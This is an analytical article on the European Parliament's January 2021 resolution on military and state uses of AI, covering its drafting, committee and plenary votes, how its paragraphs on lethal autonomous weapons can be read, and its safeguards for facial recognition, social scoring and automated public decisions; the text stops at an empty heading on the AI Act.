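# The European Parliament's January 2021 resolution on military and state uses of AI

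## How the report was written and adopted

On 20 January 2021 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on how international law applies to military and state uses of artificial intelligence (AI). It passed by 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions. Its 96 paragraphs cover autonomous weapons, AI in courts, health care and public administration, facial recognition, transport, and cross-border lawsuits.

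The text came from an own-initiative report, which Parliament writes without a legislative proposal before it. Members can use such a report to state a position and ask the Commission, the Council or the member states to act, but they cannot oblige them to. Two days after the vote, the secretariat of the Council of the European Union listed the resolution among 24 non-legislative acts in *Resolutions and Decisions adopted by the European Parliament at its plenary part-session* (2021) and invited the Council to "take note" of them. The Commission sent Parliament a written response on 9 July 2021, according to the European Parliament's procedure file, *Artificial intelligence*.

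Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI) was responsible for the report and appointed Gilles Lebreton as rapporteur on 27 January 2020. Lebreton was a French member of the Rassemblement National (RN), which sat in Identity and Democracy (ID), a group of nationalist and far-right parties. A rapporteur writes the first draft and steers it through committee and plenary, where other members can rewrite it. The other six groups each named a "shadow rapporteur" to negotiate for them. Parltrack, a site that collects Parliament's records, lists Emil Radev for the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), Marcos Ros Sempere for the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), Karen Melchior for the liberal Renew group, Sergey Lagodinsky for the Greens, Angel Dzhambazki for the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) and Emmanuel Maurel for the left-wing GUE/NGL.

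### Terms and starting point

International humanitarian law is the law of armed conflict, and three of its rules recur in the resolution. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military gain. Precaution requires attackers to take practical steps to spare civilians, which can include calling off an attack. Because all three rules require judgement on the spot, a weapon that picks its own targets raises a legal problem as well as a moral one.

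The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), a body separate from the EU, describes lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) as systems that can "select and attack targets without human intervention". In paragraph 27 of its resolution, Parliament instead defined them as weapons without meaningful human control over the critical functions of selecting and attacking individual targets. A gun that finds and fires at its own targets while an operator watches and can stop it fits the Assembly's description, but it fits Parliament's only if the operator's supervision does not count as meaningful control.

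Parliament set no standard for that word. In paragraph 3 it asked that a person be able at any moment to correct, halt or disable an AI system that behaves unexpectedly or comes under cyberattack. In paragraph 26 it added conditions for military systems: the operator must fully understand the situation, the system must be predictable and reliable, and the operator must be able to break off an attack. These conditions are linked because, as PACE has pointed out, users can adjust or cancel a weapon's effects only if they can reasonably foresee how it will react. Translations of paragraph 3 also differ, with the French text referring to "véritable" (real) human control and the Bulgarian text, in the European Parliament's *Изкуствен интелект* (2021), referring to human control with no adjective.

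Parliament had already passed a resolution calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in February 2014, by 534 votes to 49 according to Stop Killer Robots' *Heed the European Parliament's Call*. It passed a second on 12 September 2018, with 82% in favour, as Conn reported in *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots* (2018). The Greens initiated this resolution, according to the European Greens' *Prohibition lethal autonomous weapon systems*. It called for EU governments to urgently adopt a common position that would keep meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapons, and for international negotiations on a ban.

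The other reference point was the Commission's White Paper on AI of 19 February 2020, which outlined future EU rules. In recital K of its report, JURI complained that the Commission had left out military uses. That omission cannot have prompted the report, since Parliament had announced the referral to JURI on 16 January, about five weeks before the White Paper appeared. A committee amendment added the recital later.

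### From working document to committee text

Lebreton presented a working document on 29 April 2020, much of it about military uses. He described his plan in the explanatory statement to the committee report, the European Parliament's *Rapport sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2021). The plan was to set out principles for every military use of AI, from logistics to real-time decision aids, then add further principles for LAWS because of their particular danger, and finally discuss the role of the European Defence Fund, which was already paying for military research involving AI. JURI debated the plan on 16 June. Several members wanted the report to cover state authority outside the military as well, and Lebreton chose health and justice. Some also wanted it to cover private international law, the rules that decide which country's courts and laws govern a cross-border dispute. He added a short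 passage on this at the end, and explained that it was short because Parliament limits the length of such reports.

The draft report followed on 14 July and the committee's amendments on 15 September. Parltrack lists 387 amendments to the dossier, including those to other committees' opinions. The military part grew most visibly, pushing the start of the section on state authority from paragraph 16 in Lebreton's draft to paragraph 51 in the version JURI sent to plenary.

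Four committees contributed opinions. The Committee on Foreign Affairs (AFET), whose rapporteur was Urmas Paet of Renew, was an associated committee and so was more closely involved than the others. It held its roll-call votes on 6 July 2020, according to Năvîrgeac's *Artificial intelligence* (2022), a request for access to the voting documents. The committees on the internal market and on transport also finished in July. The Committee on Civil Liberties (LIBE), whose rapporteur was Patryk Jaki of the ECR, adopted its opinion on 17 November by 56 votes to 4, with support from Socialists, Greens, liberals and ID members. JURI copied much of LIBE's wording, including the passages on independent audits (paragraph 22), facial recognition (paragraph 56) and mass surveillance and social scoring (paragraph 72).

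The weapons paragraphs had several authors. Paragraph 9 of Lebreton's draft, as it appears in members' amendments, treated LAWS as lawful only if humans keep strict control of them. A separate amendment called meaningful human intervention essential in any lethal decision, and JURI combined the two ideas in what became paragraph 34. Another amendment supplied paragraph 29, which demands an EU strategy against LAWS and a ban on "killer robots". That demand is in some tension with paragraph 34, which states when LAWS are lawful. The final text left out proposals at both extremes. One AFET amendment would have invited Russia and the United States to stop designing and producing LAWS, and one JURI amendment would have declared that no EU act should weaken the armies of member states or other NATO countries.

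### The vote in the Legal Affairs Committee

JURI adopted the report on 10 December 2020 by 16 votes to 4, with no abstentions. All seven EPP members who voted were in favour, as were the three from ID, the two from the ECR and one member without a group. Renew split evenly, with Melchior and Adrián Vázquez Lázara in favour and Pascal Durand and Stéphane Séjourné against. The Greens also split, with Heidi Hautala in favour and Lagodinsky against. Maurel cast the fourth vote against. Two of the four opponents were shadow rapporteurs, who had followed the text closely for their groups.

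Five of the 25 members on the attendance list appear in no voting column: Ibán García Del Blanco, Franco Roberti, Marcos Ros Sempere, Bettina Vollath and Tiemo Wölken. They were all the Socialists present. No abstentions were recorded, and neither the committee report nor the procedure file gives a reason for the five missing votes. The five may have been protesting against the rapporteur's group, or there may have been a disagreement inside the Socialist group or a dispute over the text. Vollath's record helps only a little in choosing between these explanations. She also sat in LIBE, and three weeks earlier she had voted for that committee's opinion alongside six ID members. She was evidently willing to share a majority with ID, though an ECR member had drafted that text and it did not contain the conditions for using LAWS.

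### The vote in plenary

Parliament voted on the report without debating it. According to the European Parliament's *Minutes of the sitting of Wednesday 20 January 2021* (2021), the ballot stayed open until 14.15, a simple majority was enough, and members could explain their votes in writing, in at most 400 words. Some members had asked for separate votes on seven paragraphs, five of them about weapons. Four of the seven went to a split vote, in which members vote on two parts of a paragraph in turn. The totals below come from the European Parliament's *Results of votes* (2021).

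| Passage | Subject | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| § 22, first part | Human oversight, transparency and explainability | 668 | 2 | 23 |
| § 22, second part | Independent audits, including of military AI | 386 | 253 | 54 |
| § 28, first part | International agreement on autonomous weapons, through the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | 396 | 257 | 39 |
| § 28, second part | EU help in aligning national approaches to military AI | 571 | 71 | 51 |
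| § 33 | An arms race in LAWS that outpaces common rules | 396 | 274 | 23 |
| § 34, first part | Human responsibility for lethal decisions; ban on systems outside all human control | 664 | 8 | 19 |
| § 34, second part | LAWS as a last resort, lawful only under strict human control | 360 | 314 | 19 |
| § 37 | LAWS only in specified cases, under published authorisation procedures | 362 | 301 | 30 |
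| § 50 | Enforcement of rules against the spread of LAWS | 417 | 215 | 61 |
| § 56, first part | Possible moratorium on facial recognition | 556 | 103 | 34 |
| § 56, second part | Assessment of the consequences before any moratorium | 345 | 323 | 25 |
| Amendment 1 | Change to § 72, on mass surveillance and social scoring | 223 | 454 | 16 |
| Whole resolution | | 364 | 274 | 52 |

Parliament rejected the only amendment and kept every contested passage, so the adopted text differs from JURI's only in editorial details, such as updated references to the Official Journal.

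The vote on paragraph 34 divided exactly as it had at the committee stage. Almost nobody opposed making humans answerable for decisions over life and death, or banning weapons wholly outside human control. But the words that LAWS "are lawful only if they are subject to strict human control" were kept by a margin of 46 votes. The second part of paragraph 56 asked the Commission to study the effects of a moratorium first. Without those words, the paragraph would have asked the Commission to consider a moratorium directly, so the 323 members who voted against them were voting for a firmer request, whatever their individual motives.

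### Rapporteur or content

This was a narrow result for the subject. The 364 votes in favour were 53% of those cast, including abstentions, compared with the 82% reported for 2018. An October 2020 vote is a closer comparison, because an election and Britain's departure had changed Parliament's membership since 2018. The same Parliament then adopted a resolution on the ethics of AI by 559 votes to 44 with 88 abstentions, according to Parltrack, which is 81% in favour. The ethics resolution requested general legislation and came from a Socialist rapporteur, García Del Blanco, one of the five who cast no recorded vote on Lebreton's report two months later. The two resolutions differed in both subject and rapporteur, and the vote totals alone don't show which difference mattered.

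Some members may have voted against the report because of the rapporteur's party. It drew 274 votes against, while six other reports on the same day's list, none of them from an ID rapporteur, drew between 8 and 139. On 21 January Lebreton announced the adoption of "the RN report on artificial intelligence", in a statement quoted in the commentary *European Parliament's Report on Artificial Intelligence*. Members who expected him to describe it that way had a reason to vote no whatever it contained.

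The votes on individual paragraphs suggest that few members accepted the text but rejected its author, because opposition fell at the final vote. The whole resolution received 274 votes against, compared with 314 for the last-resort clause, 301 for the authorisation clause and 323 for the assessment clause on facial recognition. Its 364 votes in favour were close to the 360 and 362 for the two weapons clauses. Abstentions rose to 52, which may include some members who disliked those clauses but did not want to defeat the report. Facial recognition had also divided Parliament under other rapporteurs. In October 2020, members rejected a GUE/NGL amendment for a moratorium in public spaces, as Agence Europe reported in *Parliament supports a mandatory liability regime for high risk artificial intelligence systems*.

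The other groups did not strictly boycott ID. In JURI, 13 of the 16 votes for the report came from outside the group. During the same week's session, Parliament adopted one ID amendment to a different report, on the monitoring of EU law, by 309 votes to 259, and rejected ID's others.

Disagreement over content is enough to explain the size of the opposition to the resolution, and the weapons clauses are the most likely cause. Party feeling may have added to the opposition or made some members readier to object to those clauses. The European Parliament's results list gives totals without a breakdown by group, so it cannot show whether the 274 members who opposed the resolution were largely the same people as the 314 who opposed the last-resort clause. The committee vote is a rough guide to which groups they came from. All the opposition there came from Renew, the Greens and the Left, while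 the Socialists took neither side and no EPP, ECR or ID member opposed the report.

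## Whether the resolution bans autonomous weapons or permits them under conditions

The Socialists, who had cast no recorded vote in committee, opposed the report in plenary. On the day of the vote, the S&D Group said the text blurred Parliament's 2018 call for a ban on killer robots and crossed a red line on human control, and that it wanted a firmer position on facial recognition. Parliament's press service nonetheless presented the text as a call for a ban. Its summary, *Guidelines for military and non-military use of Artificial Intelligence*, listed the need for an "EU strategy prohibiting lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS). The text gives some support to both accounts, and the defence publisher Janes had reported both in one article in December. The article opened with an international ban on LAWS, then quoted the Legal Affairs Committee's statement that LAWS should be a last resort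 and lawful only under human control.

### The ban reading

In paragraph 27, Parliament recalled its demand for a common EU position to prevent the development, production and use of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) that can attack without meaningful human control, and for negotiations to prohibit them. In paragraph 29, it called for a strategy against LAWS and a ban on killer robots. In paragraph 32, it repeated its position on banning LAWS, this time without limiting the ban to systems that lack meaningful human control, and regretted that no worldwide convention covers their use.

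The best evidence is at the end of paragraph 27, where the European Parliament insisted that human operators, never AI, must make the decision to select a target and use lethal force with any weapon that has some degree of autonomy. This rule applies however lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) are defined. A weapon whose software chooses the target breaks the rule, even if a person is watching closely.

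Supporters of the ban reading still have to explain why Parliament also set conditions for using LAWS. Their best answer is that the conditions are provisional. With no treaty in force, states can develop these weapons now, so Parliament had reason to ask for restraint while it pressed for a prohibition. States similarly restricted landmines in a protocol to the 1980 UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) before many of them banned anti-personnel mines in 1997.

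### The conditional reading

The conditions are detailed enough to be taken seriously. Paragraph 34 makes LAWS a last resort under strict human control and requires that a person be able to take command at any time. Paragraph 37 limits LAWS to specific cases and requires each state, in NATO or not, to set out its authorisation procedures in advance, in texts open to the public or at least to its national parliament. Under paragraphs 38 to 40, LAWS must comply with the CCW, particularly its rule against excessively injurious weapons, should be covered by the Arms Trade Treaty, and should not be given a human appearance, in case people confuse humans with robots.

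The authorisation procedure suggests that the resolution permits some lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Paragraph 34 also bans, without exception, systems outside all human control and oversight ("human off the loop"), which would be unnecessary if Parliament had already ruled out every LAWS. In paragraph 27, Parliament objected to LAWS "capable of attack without meaningful human control", and the funding exclusion in paragraph 41 has a similar qualifier. Both phrases imply that other LAWS exist.

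The landmine comparison is reasonable as policy but has little basis in the text. None of the conditions has an expiry date or refers to a future treaty. In paragraph 49, Parliament asked for a binding international instrument that would settle definitions, human control over critical functions and human responsibility, which is closer to a treaty regulating autonomous weapons than one banning them.

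The resolution's structure better supports the reading that it permits autonomous weapons under conditions, although its more explicit statements favour a ban. Neither reading fits neatly with Parliament's definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS).

### One munition under both paragraphs

A loitering munition is a small armed drone that circles an area until it finds something to attack. Its software might pick out a vehicle that matches a stored profile and give an operator watching the video ten seconds to abort; otherwise, the munition dives. This is a "human-on-the-loop" weapon, because a person can stop the attack but need not start it. Wikipedia's *Lethal autonomous weapon* traces the terminology to a 2012 Human Rights Watch report.

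Because Parliament defined LAWS by their lack of meaningful human control, the result for this munition depends on what "meaningful" and "strict" require.

| Assumption about control | Definition and ban in paragraph 27 | Condition in paragraph 34 |
|---|---|---|
| The power to abort is meaningful control | Not a LAWS, so outside the ban | Does not apply, since it covers only LAWS |
| The power to abort is not meaningful control, and "strict" demands at least as much as "meaningful" | A LAWS, and banned | Unlawful, as every LAWS must be |
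| The power to abort is not meaningful control, but it is enough for "strict" control | A LAWS, and banned | Lawful as a last resort |

Under the first assumption, the munition is not covered by the last-resort rule or the published authorisation procedure, which were the main safeguards against this sort of weapon. The second assumption makes paragraph 34 pointless, because a weapon under strict control would no longer be a LAWS. The third is the closest to the wording of paragraph 34, where Parliament linked strict control to a person's ability to take command, but it produces a plain contradiction. Under all three assumptions, the munition breaks the rule at the end of paragraph 27, because the software selected the vehicle.

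If an enemy jams the radio link, the operator can no longer abort the attack, and the munition becomes a "human off the loop" system, which paragraph 34 bans in all circumstances. This is plausible, since UN experts reported in 2021 on weapons programmed to attack without a data connection between operator and munition (quoted in the European Student Think Tank's *Towards Comprehensive Regulation*, 2025). Designers could make a munition break off its attack whenever the link fails, but Parliament did not ask for this, so a weapon that was lawful at launch could become unlawful during the attack.

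### Whether a two-tier rule removes the conflict

In May 2021, four months after Parliament's vote, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed a two-tier rule that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. The ban would cover weapons whose effects their users cannot adequately understand and predict, and weapons that target people. The rule would limit the targets, duration, area and situations of use of all other autonomous weapons, and require a human supervisor able to intervene in time. In October 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president jointly called for "clear prohibitions and restrictions", Computer Weekly reported.

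Parliament's text would set a two-tier rule if it defined LAWS more broadly. The ICRC uses the term for any weapon with autonomy in its critical functions, and PACE adopted that usage. Under that definition, the ban in paragraph 27 would cover LAWS without meaningful human control, and the conditions in paragraphs 34 and 37 to 40 would cover the rest. One JURI amendment, listed on Parltrack, would have come close to this by defining LAWS as weapons that can identify a target and decide to attack it without human intervention. Parliament instead kept its narrower 2018 definition, even though the conditions it set make sense only for a wider class of weapons.

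This reading is probably the most coherent account of what the majority wanted, and it removes the logical contradiction. But it requires treating the unqualified ban in paragraph 32 as if it were qualified, and it still doesn't fit the rule that humans must select every target.

The change of definition also doesn't show which tier the munition belongs in. The ICRC's proposal does better here because it relies on features that are easier to check than the quality of control. It would ban a munition that targets individual soldiers, even one with an abort button, while a predictable munition that targets radar stations could be lawful within limits. Parliament did not distinguish between targeting people and targeting objects. Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign, wants a treaty to ban both weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control and weapons that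 target people.

### Other faults in the drafting

Paragraph 30 requires AI used in a military context, at a minimum, to be able to tell combatants from non-combatants and to recognise when a fighter surrenders or is out of action. Paragraph 31 requires that AI be unable to make autonomous decisions involving distinction, proportionality and precaution, so the software must be able to identify combatants but must not decide autonomously on that basis.

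The two paragraphs came from consecutive JURI amendments (insertions 8b and 8c), which suggests that their drafters thought them compatible. They are compatible for a system that only advises, where the software labels a figure as a combatant and a person decides whether the label is right and whether to fire. Parliament likewise assigned the proportionality assessment to a human in paragraph 25. The loitering munition doesn't fit this arrangement, because its label triggers the attack unless someone objects.

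Paragraph 30 is also too broad. It applies to AI "used in a military context", as the JURI amendment put it, and not only to weapons. It therefore covers programs that process soldiers' health data, which Parliament welcomed in paragraph 13, even though such programs don't need to recognise a surrender.

Paragraph 7 has a different fault. In it, Parliament asked AI researchers to build "this principle" into military systems, but the paragraph before it describes AI as an opportunity to strengthen European security, which is not a principle that can be built into a weapon. The phrase came from AFET's draft opinion, where it followed the Martens Clause, under which the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience protect people in war even where no treaty applies. JURI's amendments put the request to researchers ahead of the clause, which is in paragraph 15 of the final text.

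In AFET's draft, the Martens Clause was the "ultimate test" of whether an army may use an AI system in war. In the adopted text, the clause applies to the future international framework, so it constrains treaty negotiators and no longer serves directly as a test for each weapon. Paragraph 7 also kept a statement that no authority may make exceptions to "these principles" or certify "such a system". AFET presumably meant a system that violates the Martens Clause. Read literally, the sentence now forbids anyone to certify any military AI, yet Parliament called for rigorous certification in paragraph 14.

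### Objections from both sides

Some members thought that any restraint would leave Europe weaker. One AFET amendment included a warning that authoritarian states would ignore the EU's human-centred rules and seek military superiority at the member states' expense. Another stated that legal concerns must respect countries' "capacity to defend themselves". Neither statement is in the adopted text, though paragraph 15 retains a related proposal to track military AI in authoritarian states.

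Parliament accepted much of the reasoning behind these amendments. Paragraph 33, taken almost word for word from an AFET amendment, attributes the arms race to secrecy and to each state's interest in having the fastest and most effective offensive weapons, regardless of the law. If that is right, a state that complies with a ban cannot easily tell whether its rivals do. Paragraph 47 adds that allies are putting AI into their own forces and that European units must be able to operate alongside them. A unit that has to wait for a person to assess each target may slow down allied units that don't.

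But the arms race is also a reason to agree on rules early, and Parliament cited it in paragraph 49 when it asked for faster negotiations. Paragraph 36 encourages states to assess what AI weapons could add to their security, but warns that bad code or a cyberattack could make such a weapon malfunction. AFET members worked from a draft that praised the technology's potential to "reduce human error". In the final version, the stated benefit is that AI supports and improves human decisions, which keeps a person in the process.

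In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) make a moral case against autonomous weapons that applies even if the weapons follow the rules of war better than people do. On that view, the assessment Parliament encouraged in paragraph 36 could not by itself justify removing the human.

The Left objected from the opposite side. Mick Wallace, an Irish member, proposed that the UN should work to ban the application of AI in military affairs, according to Parltrack's *6 Amendments of Mick WALLACE related to 2020/2013(INI)*. Emmanuel Maurel, the Left's shadow rapporteur, challenged the opening claim that the UN Charter guides European defence policy. His amendment said that the EU and its member states only "endeavour" to follow those principles, subject to their NATO obligations and the way the United States implements them, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Emmanuel MAUREL related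 to 2020/2013(INI)*.

The best argument for a wider ban came in an amendment to the civil liberties committee's opinion. Its argument was that AI systems are complex and behave in ways their designers did not foresee, so nobody can reliably define "meaningful human oversight" or monitor it in a war. On this view, armies would deploy the weapons while negotiators spent years on the definition. The amendment therefore called for an immediate ban on all autonomous weapons, "not just fully autonomous weapons". Parliament's own text supports the concern about definitions, since much of the munition example depended on one undefined word. But the ban is harder to defend, because it could include defences against incoming rockets, where a person may have no time to approve each interception and the target is usually not a human being.

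The US government has avoided the word "control". Its policy requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The policy does not prohibit weapons that select and attack targets on their own, but requires them to be certified. Commanders and operators can exercise this judgement before launch. In a monograph written for the US Department of War, Deveraux (2026) argues that humans always control LAWS because they design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. Deveraux still wants the department to define appropriate judgement throughout an engagement. But if designing a weapon and giving it a mission are enough, almost any weapon is under human control, including the munition after its link has failed.

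### What a human must do

The disagreement about bans and conditions is about what the operator has to do. Roff and Moyes (2021) note that proponents of "meaningful human control" left its details open to encourage discussion and agreement. The idea rests on two premises, that a machine should not apply force without human control and that a person who merely presses a button when a computer prompts them is not really exercising control. Parliament addressed the first premise with the ban on "off the loop" systems, but the second is harder to turn into a rule. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, calls the standard useless and potentially harmful unless someone refines it, and proposes to judge each system by time, geography and discernment.

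Some of Parliament's requirements are stricter than others. The munition meets the one in paragraph 3 because its operator has the power to intervene, though only for ten seconds. It probably fails paragraph 26, which also requires full understanding of the situation and an ability to notice when circumstances change. An operator who has only the munition's video and the software's label has no independent way to discover that the "military truck" is a school bus. The munition probably also creates the risk Parliament warned of in paragraph 22, that people will base decisions solely on machine-generated data, profiles and recommendations.

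Paragraph 25 again makes the resolution's position less clear, since it requires the AI system itself to be able to detect changes in its surroundings. AFET members had proposed competing versions of this sentence, one giving the task to the system and another to the operator. The final text gives it to both and contains no rule for cases where their assessments differ.

Experts outside Parliament disagree mainly about when humans must exercise control. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) discuss a Dutch approach under which commanders exercise it while planning the attack. They find this unhelpful for targets that appear unexpectedly, and deeply problematic where civilians are present. They also doubt that one standard suits every weapon, since milder control may be adequate for a system that shoots down rockets. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*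 (2016) says control must cover individual attacks as well as overall operations. The *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group of academics, describe what this would involve. At the highest level of control, the operator knows the target area at the time of the attack, has enough time to consider the target's nature and significance and the attack's incidental or accidental effects, and can quickly call the attack off.

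Sari (2026) gives a legal reason for looking at the individual attack. Attackers have a duty to verify their targets, which Sari divides into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status and singling out the particular person or object. The duty concerns the actual target, so nobody can complete it before knowing what that target is. When the operator launches the loitering munition, there is no particular vehicle to verify. Either the operator or the software carries out the remaining checks in the ten seconds before impact.

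Parliament's text is closer to this position than to the Dutch or American one. It required control over critical functions during use as well as beforehand (paragraph 35), and human judgement in choosing targets (paragraph 27). A commander's decision to launch would therefore not meet these requirements on its own, and a brief chance to abort would meet them only if the operator could really assess the target in that time. Parliament cited no evidence in the military paragraphs on whether operators can do so under pressure, with several munitions to watch.

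## What the resolution asked of public authorities that use AI, and what became law

In paragraphs 51 to 76, Parliament dealt with officials who sign whatever a computer recommends, the civilian counterparts of an operator with ten seconds to stop a munition. These paragraphs fall under the heading "state authority", Parliament's term for the powers of courts, administrations and other public bodies. Parliament wanted to ban one use of AI, considered suspending another, and accepted most others with safeguards.

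### Social scoring and facial recognition

In paragraph 72, Parliament asked for an explicit ban on mass social scoring, in which an authority monitors and rates citizens. The ban would apply where public authorities use the scores to restrict citizens' rights. This wording does not cover a private company that rates its customers, and arguably does not cover a city that rewards well-rated residents and takes nothing from the others. Parliament described mass surveillance as a threat to fundamental rights, but asked only for controls in line with international law. Patrick Breyer, a member of the Greens group, had wanted a ban on AI for mass surveillance in the October 2020 resolution on AI ethics, according to Parltrack's *3 Amendments of Patrick BREYER related to 2020/2012(INL)*.

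In paragraph 56, Parliament asked the Commission to assess a moratorium on facial recognition before considering one. The moratorium would cover use by public authorities in public spaces, schools and health-care buildings, and by police in semi-public places such as airports. It would last until technical standards fully respected fundamental rights, the results were free of bias, and strict safeguards prevented abuse.

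An earlier amendment to the opinion of the civil liberties committee (LIBE), listed on Parltrack, was firmer. It would have asked the Commission to consider "an absolute ban" in public spaces, schools and health-care buildings, with a moratorium only for police in semi-public places. LIBE replaced the ban with a moratorium and put the assessment first. *European Parliament Guidelines Call for Moratorium on Facial Recognition* (2021), a news item from the US privacy group EPIC, nevertheless described Parliament as "proposing a moratorium".

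### Safeguards for other uses

Parliament wanted safeguards because AI can bias official decisions and harm citizens (paragraph 52). It asked member states to assess the risks before automating the work of public authorities (paragraph 53) and to carry out impact assessments before an authority deploys a system (paragraph 62). While a system is running, its algorithms should be explainable and a regulator should oversee it. An authority that used AI to reach a decision would have to tell the person affected (paragraph 58). That person could challenge the decision and choose to have the challenge resolved without AI.

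In paragraph 53, Parliament only invited member states to consider supervision by a qualified professional and rules of professional ethics. It repeated the invitation almost word for word in paragraph 71, apparently because the Legal Affairs Committee (JURI) accepted one version as an amendment and copied the other from the Civil Liberties Committee (LIBE).

A more serious fault is that paragraph 58 entitles people to the information mentioned in the previous paragraph, which in the European Parliament's committee report is about cybersecurity. The reference probably dates from Lebreton's draft, where the previous paragraph was about AI systems that interact with people in public services. JURI dropped that paragraph, so the text no longer specifies what information affected people should receive.

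Parliament also asked, in paragraph 76, that creators of deepfakes (realistic forged images, audio or video) be obliged to label them as not original, with strict limits on their use in elections. In paragraph 51, it warned that powerful private groups with the most advanced AI could challenge or even replace public authority, especially if a non-EU country owned them. A ministry that cannot inspect its benefits software, or run it without the supplier, has already given up some control over its decisions. Parliament's remedy was for member states to depend less on foreign data, which would not help much where the supplier is European.

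### Judges and doctors

In paragraphs 69 and 92, Parliament insisted that AI cannot replace a human in passing judgment. Judges who use evidence produced by AI must give reasons for their decisions, and under paragraph 73 they can never give up final responsibility. Paragraph 73 also protects each person's right to reach a public official, and the official's right to decide personally and depart from the AI's output. An earlier version gave these protections only to judges and people seeking access to a judge. The final wording seems to extend them to the whole administration, although the paragraph still begins with the use of AI in justice. Wahl (2021), in *EP Input on AI*, took the broader view that AI must remain a tool to assist decisions in every area the state manages.

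Under paragraph 65 of the resolution, doctors should always have both the possibility and the responsibility to depart from the solution AI gives. That responsibility prevents a doctor from blaming the software for a bad treatment. But doctors may find it hard to overrule the AI, since they will have to explain why if its recommendation was correct.

On transport, Parliament asked the Commission to list high-risk sectors where AI might replace decisions by public authorities, and it wanted EU rules on cross-border damage caused by self-driving vehicles. In private international law, it thought AI could help identify the right court and the applicable law, provided that biased programming did not systematically favour one country's law.

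### Speed, review or prohibition

In paragraph 67, Parliament welcomed the prospect of faster court proceedings and noted that courts use AI to make decisions more rational and more consistent with the law. It cited no evidence that AI improves decisions in this way. The internal market committee, whose rapporteur was Andreas Schwab of the EPP, made the fullest case for efficiency in the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection* (2020). It wanted governments to develop AI to automate and simplify online services for tax, customs and consumer protection. The committee adopted the opinion by 39 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions, and only ID members withheld their support. JURI kept the general wish for AI that serves people but left out the list of services to automate.

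Efficiency matters to citizens too, since a claimant may go without money while waiting months for a correct decision. As well as speed, the internal market committee wanted human oversight of all AI and risk assessments before automation. LIBE put more weight on these protections and added impact assessments and independent audits.

Other members wanted prohibitions. One LIBE amendment would have banned automated legal and administrative decisions that people cannot contest, and included a warning about officials who rely solely on machine recommendations. LIBE dropped the ban but kept the warning, which became part of paragraph 22. Malin Björk, Clare Daly and Cornelia Ernst of the Left cast three of the four votes against LIBE's opinion. They may have found it too weak, since their group had sought a moratorium on facial recognition a month earlier.

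Campaigners argued more fully for a ban on facial recognition during the later negotiations on the AI Act. Mher Hakobyan, an adviser on AI regulation quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *European Parliament adopts ban on facial recognition*, argued that no technical fix could make remote biometric identification compatible with human rights. This technology identifies people at a distance, usually by their faces. EDRi's *European Parliament calls loud and clear for a ban* lists demands that the ban cover private companies as well as public bodies, that it include searches of recorded footage, and that every exception be deleted.

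There is good reason to treat facial recognition differently from benefits software. A review of a benefit refusal can restore the money, but a camera has to scan everyone in a square to find one person, and a human who later checks the match cannot undo the scans. However, a total ban would also stop police from using the technology to look for an abducted child. In October 2021, Parliament voted 377 to 248 to call for a moratorium on police facial recognition that, according to Parliament's summary, would exempt systems used only to identify victims of crime.

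### A benefit refusal

Suppose a welfare office's software gives each application a fraud-risk score from 0 to 100. An official sees a score of 87 and signs a refusal without opening the file.

An official who refuses a claim by relying solely on machine output does what Parliament warned against in paragraph 22, but Parliament did not specify there what should happen to the refusal. Paragraph 58 would let the claimant learn that the office had used AI and have a challenge decided without it, even if the official had studied the file. One amendment referred to decisions based "solely or largely" on AI output, but the final text has no such threshold.

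Under paragraph 61, the outcome for a welfare claimant depends on whether the decision was fully automated. The paragraph restates Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR allows exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent, and where EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights. Parliament mentioned only the last exception. It also limited the rule on legal effects to adverse ones, which is closer to the wording of the EU's 2016 directive on police data. These differences matter little to the claimant, because a refusal is adverse and a welfare claim rarely involves a contract or freely given consent.

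An office whose official never opened the file will argue that a human still made the decision. European data protection authorities had already rejected this sort of argument in guidelines they revised in 2018. They expect a reviewer to consider all the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the outcome.

The EU Court of Justice went further on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and the applicant wanted to know how the agency had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing a score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection, because the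 agency would deny having made a decision and the lender could not explain the score.

If an outside company produced the score of 87, the ruling's reasoning applies well to the welfare office, even though the Court was considering contracts. The office relied on the score completely, so the score would count as the decision despite the official's signature. If the office produced the score itself, the ruling fits less closely because there is no third party. The refusal would probably still count as fully automated, because the official added nothing.

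In both cases, the refusal breaches Article 22 unless a law authorises such decisions with suitable safeguards, so a legislature could make the office's practice lawful. The Court expressed serious doubts about whether the German provision on credit scoring met that standard, but left the question to the German court. A LIBE amendment would have stated that any law authorising such decisions must at least give people a right to human intervention, but Parliament adopted only a reference to "appropriate" safeguards.

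The case is harder when an official spends two minutes on the file and then follows the score. The Court did not set a threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score. Paragraph 58 would be most useful here, because the claimant would not have to prove how much the official relied on the software.

### What the AI Act requires

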